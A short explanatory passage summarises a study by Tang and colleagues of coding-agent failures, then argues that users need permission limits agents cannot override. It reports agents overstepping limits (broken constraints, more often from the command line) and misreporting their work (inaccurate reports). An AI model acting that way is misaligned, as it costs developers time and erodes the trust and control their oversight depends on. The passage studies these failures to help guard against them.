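Over the period that Tang and colleagues studied, the overall rate of visible failures fell, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Broken constraints were more common when developers worked with the agent from the command line (49% of episodes) than inside a code editor (32%). About 90% of all failures took up the developer's time and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage.

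Agents can do more harm as they become more capable. Better inference of people's intentions won't stop an agent that oversteps limits it has correctly understood. The people who give such an agent access to their files and accounts will need restrictions it can't override, such as permission to read a folder but not to delete anything in it.
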